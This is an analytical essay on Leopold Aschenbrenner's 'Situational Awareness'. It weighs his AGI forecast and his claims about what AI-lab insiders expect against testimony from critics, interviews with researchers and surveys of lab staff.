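# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and what AI insiders in San Francisco expect

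## What the essays say and whose expectations they report

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, published online in June 2024, is a 165-page series of essays about the near future of artificial intelligence. Aschenbrenner had been a researcher at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, until that spring. He forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of a skilled professional in most cognitive jobs, by about 2027. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work, by the end of the decade, amid a race with China and a US government programme to run the whole effort.

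Aschenbrenner also writes that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies ("labs"), grasp how near and how consequential all this is. He calls this situational awareness, borrowing a phrase that, as Fortune (2025) noted, was already familiar in AI circles. There it usually means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. His claim about these few hundred people makes the essays look like evidence of what insiders privately expect. Insiders here are people who work or recently worked at the companies building the most capable models, and their close social circle. The strength of that evidence depends on which beliefs Aschenbrenner actually ascribes to insiders and how he learned of them.

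### Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at nineteen, according to The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. At OpenAI he joined the Superalignment team, which, according to Silicon UK, was meant to keep the company's research from inadvertently creating a rogue superintelligence. He studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising machines smarter than themselves.

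OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo of the technology news site The Information reported, citing one unnamed source, that the company had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Two months later, Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, as quoted by NDTV, that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. Transformer reported in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* that he also said HR had formally warned him after he complained to the board about weak security, and that OpenAI had given this complaint as a reason for firing him. OpenAI disputed his account and alleged that the document contained sensitive information, which he denies.

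The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #8* that the fuller story came from Aschenbrenner alone. In that story, he refused to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation after the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Woo and Palazzolo describe him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who took part in the attempt. So Aschenbrenner knew the company as an insider, but one who belonged to a particular camp, and he wrote the essays after a bitter exit. He also launched an investment fund alongside them.

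### The forecast, step by step

Aschenbrenner forecasts by extending trend lines. He tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, and measures its growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is roughly a factor of three. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation for the same performance adds one OOM, just as a tenfold larger cluster of chips would.

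He estimates that both parts grow by about half an OOM a year. He relies on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and concedes that the figure for algorithms in language models is less certain because the leading labs no longer publish their improvements.

Aschenbrenner's yearly rates do not, at first, seem to add up to his total. Half an OOM a year from each part makes one OOM a year, or 4 OOMs (a factor of 10,000) in the four years from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner gives a factor of about 100,000, which is 5 OOMs.

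The detailed estimates in chapter I explain the missing factor of ten. Aschenbrenner thinks 2 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computing power are very likely by the end of 2027, which means a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He calls something closer to 3 OOMs, at $100 billion or more, only plausible. He expects algorithms to add between 1 and 3, with a best guess of 2. The total ranges from 3 to 6, and his best guess is about 5. He doesn't break down the 5, but if algorithms contribute 2, computing power has to contribute 3, and chapter II describes the training clusters of 2027 as approaching 3 OOMs larger. The headline figure therefore assumes the cluster he thought plausible, since the one he thought very likely would give a total of 4.

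| OOMs of effective compute | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Rounded rates over four years | Chapter I, range to end of 2027 | Chapter I, implied best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 | about 3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 | about 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6 | about 5 |

Some of the gap may also come from the starting date. In a later chapter he dates the GPT-4 cluster to 2022 and puts clusters 2 OOMs larger in about 2026 and 3 OOMs larger in about 2028. On that schedule, the 2027 cluster would be 2.5 OOMs larger, which brings the total to 4.5 OOMs, and rounding accounts for the remaining gap.

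The number of OOMs matters because Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a comparison with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2, from 2019, could string together a few plausible sentences. Aschenbrenner likens it to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He expects another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, which should take models from the level of a smart high-schooler to roughly that of a PhD or an expert. Five OOMs would match the earlier jump, while four would fall below the low end of its range.

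Besides effective compute, Aschenbrenner counts what he calls unhobbling, which means changes that release abilities a model already has. He thinks the two are of similar importance but does not try to measure them on the same scale. In one of his examples, systems built on the same underlying GPT-4 went from 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent on a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, through tools, surrounding software and better training after the main run. He wants three more such changes in the years ahead: models should absorb the context of a workplace as a new employee does, use a computer as people do, and think for longer. He reckons that the few hundred tokens (word fragments) a chatbot of 2024 could string together coherently correspond to minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens to months. Together these changes would produce a "drop-in remote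 worker", and his test for AGI is that it can fully do an AI researcher's or engineer's job.

He says this could fail because the labs were running out of internet text to train on, and he sees "a very real chance things stall out". He also says unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots.

If it does not fail, AI systems start to do AI research, which begins the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from AGI to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, which could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips could match the output of about 170 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human ones at a leading lab. He supposes that they speed up progress in algorithms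 only tenfold, because experiments still need scarce computing power. At that speed, 5 OOMs of progress, which would take ten years at half an OOM a year, would take one year.

The remaining chapters are about power between states. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner an advantage like the one the US-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. With technology two or three decades ahead of Iraq's, the coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. He thinks China could reach superintelligence by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. If the American lead were two years, there would be time to pause for safety, but two months would be too short. He therefore expects a government AGI effort, which he calls The Project, by 2027 or 2028. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he compares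 its arrival to March 2020, when Washington went from ignoring Covid to spending trillions within a few weeks. He insists that he is mainly describing what will happen, whether or not people like it.

### What he ascribes to insiders, and what he does not

Aschenbrenner told readers of his website that he meant each essay to stand on its own. Perhaps for that reason, others often retell the essays as a single set of beliefs held by people in San Francisco. That set contains at least three claims, and Aschenbrenner attributes each one to different people.

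In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner says without qualification that the people who invented and built the technology "think AGI will be developed this decade". He claims less about what they expect afterward, writing that many of them, across "a fairly wide spectrum", take very seriously the possibility that the road to superintelligence will run as he describes. Chapter II similarly says that many senior scientists at the labs find a rapid intelligence explosion "strikingly plausible". Neither statement amounts to a forecast, since someone who gave the explosion a one in five chance could still take it very seriously.

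AGI by 2027 is Aschenbrenner's own extrapolation. In chapter I he calls it "strikingly plausible", though elsewhere he is bolder ("We are on course for AGI by 2027"). He is more cautious in an addendum, where he argues that we should be unsure how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) AGI requires, but that the most probable single year falls late in this decade because the world is passing through OOMs unusually fast. He grants that reasonable people can disagree about the median, the year by which the chance of AGI reaches one half. He also offers a slower schedule, in which systems automate over 90 per cent of AI research in 2027 or 2028 and the tenfold speed-up comes a year later. When he describes what lab staff believe, the date he gives is this decade, which allows up to three years beyond 2027.

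Aschenbrenner reports that he had brought up the government project, which he calls The Project, "a lot" with his San Francisco friends over the previous year. He was most surprised by how surprised they were. They "simply haven't considered the possibility", he writes, though once they had, most agreed that it seemed obvious. This is poor evidence that insiders were privately expecting a Manhattan Project, because his friends were responding to a case he had just made, and they agreed only that the state would of course step in if the labs really built superintelligence. If anything, their surprise is fairly good evidence that most of the insiders he knew in 2023 and early 2024 were not expecting one. In the chapter on China, he also complains that those who herald AGI in San Francisco ignore its implications for national security.

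Retellings blur what the essays say as well as whose expectations they report. A *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worried about AI risk write, states that "AGI will soon be nationalised". Aschenbrenner allows for nationalisation but expects a smoother process, in which labs agree more or less voluntarily to merge under a contract like those the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

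Aschenbrenner does not portray San Francisco as being of one mind either. In the closing chapter, he describes a debate split between "doomers" and "e/accs". "Doomers" usually means people who think advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity, and many of them want development to pause. The e/accs, short for effective accelerationists, want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible, and they tend to treat talk of catastrophe as an obstacle. Aschenbrenner is rude about both. He credits doomers with foresight but calls their thinking ossified. He calls the e/accs dilettantes who, to deny the risks, end up denying AGI and expecting nothing beyond "cool chatbots". If his description is even roughly fair, some people around the labs did not share the expectation he ascribes to those who built the technology.

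He contrasts both camps with a position he named "AGI realism", on which he says "the smartest people in the space have converged". It holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the dangers are real but manageable. This convergence is hard to reconcile with the previous chapter, because friends who already saw superintelligence as a national security matter should not have been so startled by the idea that the national security state would take it over. Perhaps the smartest people and the surprised friends were different people, but he names no one in either group, so readers can't check. His use of "converged" reads more like an attempt to win people over to the position than a report of who holds it.

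### How he knows

In a note at the front of the essays, Aschenbrenner writes that although he used to work at OpenAI, everything in them comes from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field, or "SF-gossip". He had good reason to say so, having lost his job two months earlier over an alleged leak. By his own account, then, the essays disclose no internal forecast, roadmap or confidential result from any lab. His reports of what colleagues think must come mostly from the gossip.

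He then thanks nine people by name for "formative discussions", among them Sutskever, to whom he dedicates the essays, and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever. Being thanked did not mean agreeing with the essays. One of the nine, James Bradbury, supplied what Aschenbrenner calls, in chapter II, perhaps the most compelling counterargument he has heard to the intelligence explosion. Bradbury asks why, if more research effort would speed things up so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading labs. His answer is that they lack the computing power, and that automated researchers would lack it too. Aschenbrenner replies that the good academics number only in the thousands, that most have worked on the wrong problems without access to the labs' accumulated know-how, and that machines could make up for scarce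 chips by thinking far more before each experiment.

Most of the other reports of lab opinion in the essays rest on less evidence. In chapter I, Aschenbrenner writes that industry insiders "seem to be very bullish" about getting around the shortage of training data. His support is one public remark by Dario Amodei, head of the rival lab Anthropic, who guessed on a podcast that the shortage would not block progress. To support the view that automated researchers could make better use of scarce computing power, Aschenbrenner says he asked some colleagues at AI labs, who agreed that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well would save a factor of three to ten on most projects. The question and answer are specific, but they concern a technical detail rather than a date. Elsewhere he only supposes what "just about every researcher at OpenAI" would agree to.

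Chapter IIIb, on security, is more revealing because it compares what the labs say with what they do. Aschenbrenner writes that the labs say they are building AGI this decade but guard their discoveries no better than an ordinary start-up would. When he raises the subject, people nod, agree that "of course, we'll all be in a bunker", and smirk. He thinks commercial pressure and start-up habits override what people know to be true. He may be right, but people who say they expect AGI soon and only half believe it could also behave this way, and he does not discuss that possibility. Security was also the subject of his quarrel with OpenAI.

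In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner says that thousands of people across the labs have access to the most important secrets. If only a few hundred people anywhere understand what is coming, as he also says, then most of those with access do not, and the view he describes belongs to a minority inside the labs as well as outside them. He gives no sign of having counted either group. The essays are one well-placed participant's summary of what his own circle says. He does not say whom he asked or how, and he attributes few of the views he reports to named people.

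## How readers judged the essays as a report from inside the labs

Readers who had worked at the labs or knew people there could compare Aschenbrenner's account with what they had heard. The press treated the essays as a report from inside the labs from the start. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called them a "useful, eye-opening synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations".

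The same Axios article describes his view of AGI as a minority one in the industry. According to the article, many people at OpenAI and elsewhere believe that AGI will inevitably develop out of today's language models, while the wider consensus among experts is that it won't. Both can be true, since people near the top of a few companies may well talk differently from everyone else who works on AI. If they do, a synthesis of their conversations is evidence only about those companies.

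### What people close to the labs confirmed

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI and knew Aschenbrenner from the Superalignment team, wrote on his blog in June 2024 that *Situational Awareness* was one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. In the post, he called Aschenbrenner a friend and discussed the argument, but did not say what other people at OpenAI believed. He took the scenario very seriously without committing himself to it. When a reader asked how anyone could know that the cost of extra intelligence would not start to rise exponentially, Aaronson replied that "we genuinely don't know", and that Aschenbrenner admits as much. He also thought Aschenbrenner had only weak answers to those who say nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

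Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the labs closely from outside, made two judgments that seem to conflict. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he praised Aschenbrenner for expressing views "very different from those around him" and for being right on important points that people at the labs got deeply wrong, often because nobody there had considered his position. Later that month, he suggested that Aschenbrenner might be reflecting the consensus of the major labs, and that people should have stopped acting surprised long ago when another OpenAI employee says AGI is coming in the late 2020s.

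Mowshowitz thought parts of the essays matched the labs' own plans, especially the technical chapters and much of what they say about controlling AI, while other parts were things the companies would rather avoid. He agreed most strongly with Aschenbrenner about security, where he thought the labs were failing badly. If he is right, the labs shared Aschenbrenner's timetable much more than his politics, which fits with how surprised his friends were by The Project.

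Sharon Goldman of Fortune did the most reporting on the question. For *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (2025), she spoke to more than a dozen of Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, as well as investors and other insiders, some of them anonymously. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who once shared a home with Aschenbrenner, told her that the essays crystallised what many AI researchers had felt. He added that while many concentrated on each new model, Aschenbrenner was willing to "really bet on the exponential". By his account, other researchers shared the feeling but had not followed it to its conclusion as Aschenbrenner did.

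Goldman writes that several former OpenAI colleagues dismissed Aschenbrenner as a lucky novice with no record in finance who had repackaged hype as a pitch for a hedge fund. One, now a founder, said he would not invest in a fund "drawn by a child" without strong governance. Another former OpenAI researcher credited him with a gift for the zeitgeist and perfect timing, "even if the details were wrong". The critics did not accuse him of inventing the ideas, and some people complained that his thinking wasn't especially novel. A specialist in AI governance, who called the essays a big achievement, said Aschenbrenner had written up "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs".

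Writers in late 2026 still treat Aschenbrenner as typical of a circle of AI insiders. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents a letter to his investors as summing up how Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged. The blogger Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, calls him "a stand-in for an entire philosophy" and thinks his views are probably representative of the small number of "AI true believers" who steer the technology. The evidence is mostly social: he worked at OpenAI, his wife is chief of staff to the head of Anthropic, and he shares office space with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. These ties show that he hears what insiders say, but they are weaker evidence that insiders agree with him. Varun also acknowledges that Silicon Valley is divided and limits his claim to believers in AGI, who by definition share Aschenbrenner's main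 belief.

### Who counts as aware

Aschenbrenner's claim that a few hundred people have situational awareness raises the same difficulty. If only people who expect roughly what he expects count as having it, then anyone who disagrees with him is by definition not well informed.

*Questionable Narratives of "Situational Awareness"*, a forum post by a self-described AI pessimist, compares the essays' framing to a conspiracy narrative, in which the world is asleep, a few enlightened people know what is really going on, and anyone who objects is asleep too. The author worries that people who already find AGI outlandish will recognise the pattern and stop reading, but does not suspect Aschenbrenner of bad faith.

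The comparison is a little unfair to what Aschenbrenner wrote. The post quotes his paragraph about the few hundred people, including his remark that they may turn out to be "an odd footnote in history". But it cuts the middle, where he says that whether they are right about the next few years "remains to be seen", which people who believe in conspiracies do not usually say. He also says there that these people trusted the trend lines and so correctly predicted the AI advances of the previous few years, which is a test of awareness other than agreement.

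A good record of predictions would be a respectable reason to listen to someone, but Aschenbrenner does not list the predictions or say who made them, and he leaves out anyone who trusted the same trend lines and expected too much. His own history also makes the argument awkward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, recalls Aschenbrenner asking him whether he had changed his dates for AGI, given that his supposed peers expected it later. Yudkowsky said he hadn't, and by his account Aschenbrenner reacted with disgust. In 2024 Aschenbrenner asked readers to trust a small group over the majority, but a few years earlier an appeal to what informed people think would have supported later dates for AGI.

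None of this bears on whether the forecast is correct. One reply to *Questionable Narratives* complained that it does not address whether Aschenbrenner's claims are true. A commenter under Aaronson's post who thought the extrapolation unwarranted still said it would be wrong to claim that Aschenbrenner ignores counterarguments. The circularity affects the narrower question of how widely informed people agree with him. If "a few hundred" is the number of people who agree, it cannot also show what share of those who have looked into the forecast agree.

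The number may be wrong in any case. Another of Aaronson's commenters, Y, who already expected AGI soon, thought tens of thousands of people were reaching the same conclusions from public data and found it comical to suppose otherwise. Y had stopped reading at the sentence that gave the number. After going back and reading about half of the essays, Y found them compelling and withdrew some of the criticism, but still disputed the number. If Y is right, the outlook was not rare, and people could reach it without knowing anyone in San Francisco.

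### One person's friends

The people Aschenbrenner knew were not a representative sample of people at the labs. Someone who talks about AGI a lot tends to make friends who enjoy the subject, and a colleague who thinks he is overexcited may talk to him about something else. He would then hear more agreement than there was, even if no one misled him.

The best evidence that Aschenbrenner was reporting a view others held comes from people with no wish to flatter him, who say he merely repackaged what others in the labs were already thinking. Their remarks are better evidence than Douglas's, because Douglas is a friend who had talked the essays over with him.

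Goldman's reporting still has limits. She found many of her interviewees through their connection with Aschenbrenner, and she published sixteen months after the essays had circulated throughout the industry. By then, people could easily have mistaken ideas they first read in June 2024 for what had already been common wisdom. A former OpenAI employee also told her that Aschenbrenner had previewed themes from the essays in a talk to the entire company, so some colleagues may have got the ideas from him before the essays came out.

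Remarks from June 2024, such as Mowshowitz's, avoid the problem of hindsight. That month, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum also wrote that much of the content was "the type of stuff mostly discussed in private". The critic thought Aschenbrenner's proposals pulled towards catastrophe, so the remark was not meant to help him. Together, the testimony makes it likely that ideas of this kind were circulating in and around the labs before he published, but surveys would be needed to show what share of the staff believed them.

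### The investment firm

Axios called Aschenbrenner "not a disinterested party" because he had launched an AGI fund alongside the essays. A commenter on one of Mowshowitz's posts argued more bluntly that if a man starts a fund to make money from orange dogs, we should ignore him when he explains how great and necessary they are.

Another commenter answered that if Aschenbrenner really believed all this, one would expect him to bet on it. Douglas made the same case to Goldman, describing the fund as Aschenbrenner backing his views with money. A spokesperson for the fund said that he had almost all of his net worth in it. That is a strong sign of sincerity, and it became costly when the fund lost an estimated $30 billion in July 2026, according to Lutz (2026), *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*. Mowshowitz reported that Aschenbrenner had also turned down OpenAI equity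 worth close to a million dollars because he would not sign the company's exit documents. After discussing a draft with him, Mowshowitz concluded that he meant what he wrote, though he thought Aschenbrenner also wanted to excite investors and had rather overdone the patriotism.

One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner either no longer thought the risk of human extinction was a big deal or was arguably being disingenuous. The fund appeared so quickly that some former colleagues suspected he had prepared it while still at OpenAI.

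Even if Aschenbrenner was entirely sincere, that would only establish what he believes, not what his colleagues believed. His financial interest matters to the second question because an investor profits from knowing what the market does not. He told Patel that "if AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x", and nobody could make that much on a view that everyone already held. The fund therefore gave him a reason to say that very few people understood AI and that those few were exceptionally well placed to judge. He may have believed both anyway. But because of the fund, readers should discount his picture of a small and brilliant circle more than anything else in the essays. They should discount the compute trends least, since anyone can check them.

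### Describing a race or helping to start one

Deogin (2024) also objects, in *Against Aschenbrenner*, that Aschenbrenner's essays help bring about the security race he claims to describe. Deogin relies on securitisation theory, from the study of international relations. The theory holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something, such as a nation, and the relevant audience accepts this, which lets governments take measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

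Deogin illustrates the theory with a coal plant near a border, whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if a missile killed only five people, the neighbour might bomb the launch site.

Deogin then draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers have handled threats to humanity as a whole, from nuclear weapons to the ozone hole. Sears found that they tend to fail when they see such a threat as a matter of national survival, because each then tries to get ahead of its rivals instead of agreeing on restraint. Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Deogin argues that a government would be unlikely to set up The Project unless it saw AGI as a matter of national survival. If so, Aschenbrenner is campaigning for The Project while saying that he is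 only predicting it.

Aschenbrenner's defence that he is mainly describing covers only part of what he wrote, since "America must lead" is a recommendation. His account of his friends does not help him either. If they had already expected a government project, he would have been reporting their view. Instead he was spreading an idea, and his friends accepted it so quickly that they look very like the audience in the theory. But people would react the same way to a sound forecast they had not got round to making themselves, so the anecdote fits both readings.

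A better defence is that one author could not have so much influence. Deogin concedes that states were already treating AI as a means to national supremacy before the essays appeared. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the forecasts as they stood in May 2026, finds that Washington's commercial deals and looser export controls had diverged from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. If he was trying to bring about a Manhattan Project, he had not succeeded after two years. Aaronson raised a more modest worry with Goldman, and it is harder to dismiss. He fears that people who want to accelerate AI at all costs to beat China will use the essay, even if Aschenbrenner does not agree with them.

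Whether or not the charge is fair, it affects how to read evidence about what insiders believe. From June 2024 onward, a lab employee who predicted a government takeover might have been repeating Aschenbrenner. His friends' surprise is more informative because it came before publication.

### Agreeing about the date and not about the race

Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In his *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence looks 5 or 15 years away rather than 50 or more, though he finds many holes in the arguments for this. He also agrees that a mistake could kill us all, and that the labs do not take the risks or their own security seriously enough. But he recommends nearly the opposite policy. He wants the United States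 to lead an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than humans and, as a first step, confine the most advanced work to a small number of computing clusters under common monitoring.

The disagreement comes from what each man assumes besides the date. Aschenbrenner thinks that researchers can probably learn to control superintelligence if they have some time to spare, and that no treaty would hold because the temptation to break out of it and build superintelligence first is too strong. He told Mowshowitz that a close race would almost certainly end badly, so he wants a lead long enough to spend some of it on safety. He therefore sees an early date as a reason to hurry.

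Bensinger rejects both of them. He thinks nobody is close to being able to control such a system, so a lead of a year or two would only decide which country makes the fatal mistake. On treaties, he says that governments ban things all the time, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan needs a large bureaucracy to solve several unsolved scientific problems in a handful of years. He compares this to opening a combination lock with thirty digits. On his premises, the earlier the date, the more urgent it is to stop. A commenter on his post attributed the disagreement to different estimates of the odds of disaster, putting Aschenbrenner's at something like 5 per cent and that of Bensinger's institute at 90.

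Bensinger did not work at a lab, but people who had worked at one drew the same distinction. Richard Ngo, a colleague of Aschenbrenner's at OpenAI, wrote in response to the essays that a reckless race between China and the United States was "far less inevitable" than Aschenbrenner claimed. He thought that as leaders grew more frightened, they might come to see that they all faced the same danger. A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people agree with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapprove of stoking the race. Such people may say that AGI is a few years away without accepting everything in *Situational Awareness*.

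## What other evidence shows about the expectations of lab staff

The published essays could not have influenced statements that insiders made before June 2024. Interviews and surveys can give some idea of how many people shared Aschenbrenner's outlook, because someone else chose the questions and counted the answers.

### What was already public

On 5 July 2023, eleven months before the essays, OpenAI wrote at the start of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade". The post announced the team Aschenbrenner would work on. "Could" is a weak claim, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop. But it also promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

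The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. That deadline makes little sense unless a machine can do an AI researcher's job some time before then, and that ability is Aschenbrenner's own test for AGI. The plan was a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI said it might fail. Still, it was public a year before Aschenbrenner published, and it included a date close to his and his idea of machines doing AI research.

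The announcement is weak corroboration, though, because Aschenbrenner is the first contributor it names, and Sutskever and Leike, who wrote it, are among the people he thanks in the essays. It shows that his part of OpenAI held these views by mid-2023.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, provides better evidence. In an interview that The New York Times published on 4 June 2024, he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 per cent, which some retellings turned into a conviction that it would happen. He had been a colleague of Aschenbrenner's, but he did not get this way of thinking from him. A biography on doc.surf notes that he published a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI. Even one insider's expectation needs a date, because it can change. According to another biography, *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, his median for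 AGI had shifted to the 2030s by November 2025.

In March 2025, Anthropic gave the White House similar dates, writing that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). It defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work through complex tasks for days or weeks, and operate a computer as a person does. This definition is more demanding than Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI. In the same document, the company said flatly that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In the summary on its website, Anthropic wrote that it expected these systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The three wordings range from a possibility to a prediction, so quoting only one would misrepresent how sure the company was.

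In the submission, the company also projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. Aschenbrenner had estimated that the largest clusters would use about one gigawatt in 2026 and ten in 2028, which implies roughly three in 2027 if growth is steadily exponential. So the company was planning on at least the scale he had described. But it was also asking for 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry, and an early date helped its case.

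Some prominent people inside large companies disagreed just as openly. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. François Chollet, then at Google, had long argued that an intelligence explosion was implausible. A week after the essays appeared, he told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years, because everyone had turned to language models. Neither man worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, which could have limited what they knew about the best models, but Meta was training large models of its own. LeCun also helped invent modern neural networks, so Aschenbrenner's unqualified statement that the people who invented the technology "think AGI will be developed this decade" is not true of all of them.

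The dates were hardly secret, but an outsider in 2023 could not see how many employees believed them. The intelligence explosion sounded more outlandish than an early AGI, but it too has since become respectable to discuss openly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) with Chan, Winter and colleagues.

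### What researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the most detailed independent evidence. It reports on anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from non-profits and the rest of industry.

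All seven current lab researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself. Most of them thought the path to automating AI research was fairly clear, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The four former lab researchers were divided. One PhD student said that people who raised such themes in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This supports Aschenbrenner's picture of a divide between the labs and everyone else. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

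However, people can take a scenario seriously without expecting it soon. In sixteen of the interviews, people raised doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or good data. One researcher at a leading lab objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected it to come gradually. Another said that these conversations go on at work "even if people in the labs are not believers in AGI". Aschenbrenner's report that everybody at the labs is talking about it therefore may not mean that everybody there expects it.

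Field and colleagues did not collect dates for AGI, so their study cannot directly show whether lab staff expect it by 2027, but one lab researcher came close to giving a date. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For planning purposes, the researcher assumed that this length would keep doubling every four months, and guessed that a 40-hour task was five doublings away. Five doublings would take twenty months, until about the spring of 2027. A model that can finish a week's work half the time is not AGI, but someone who plans around that schedule is thinking along the same lines as Aschenbrenner.

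The interviewees were far from a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven accepted. They found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and through contacts from an AI safety training programme, and most of the rest through papers and workshops on closely related subjects. Lab researchers who dismiss the topic had little reason to spend an hour on an interview about it. The interviewers asked everyone about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others had published that April, and described it to those who did not know it. By the time of the interviews, the participants had also had more than a year to read Aschenbrenner's essays.

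In seven interviews for the study, researchers suggested that the government might step in if a lab kept its most capable models to itself, and one lab researcher said "the FBI would raid them". By Aschenbrenner's account, his friends in 2023 had not considered that the state might take over. Perhaps the idea had spread, or perhaps these were different people answering a different question. The researchers mostly imagined the government forcing a lab to share its models, whereas Aschenbrenner predicted in The Project that the government would run the research itself.

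### Surveys

Surveys can reach many more people, but the large ones are not about lab staff. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts sent a questionnaire to people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation entirely, and the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

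This survey is useful as history because it came before the essays and did not select respondents for an interest in AGI. The field's middle estimate was about twenty years later than Aschenbrenner's, partly because the survey's definition, "every possible task", goes well beyond most cognitive jobs. Even so, the respondents together gave a one-in-ten chance to something more extreme than AGI within about four years.

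Anthropic has asked its own employees something much closer to Aschenbrenner's test. Its May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 already included a staff survey on the use of its models. In early 2026, the company asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The company reported that none of them believed the model met this threshold.

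METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that five of the 16 had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". The form defined "unlikely" as a chance below 50 per cent. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. So 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them after a follow-up conversation.

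METR also objected that the lowest answer available was "below 50 per cent", so a person who thought the chance was 45 per cent and a person who thought it was zero gave the same answer. It said that the survey's title and the wording around the key question invited low answers, and that only people who gave high answers received a follow-up. Based on its own experiments on programmers, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

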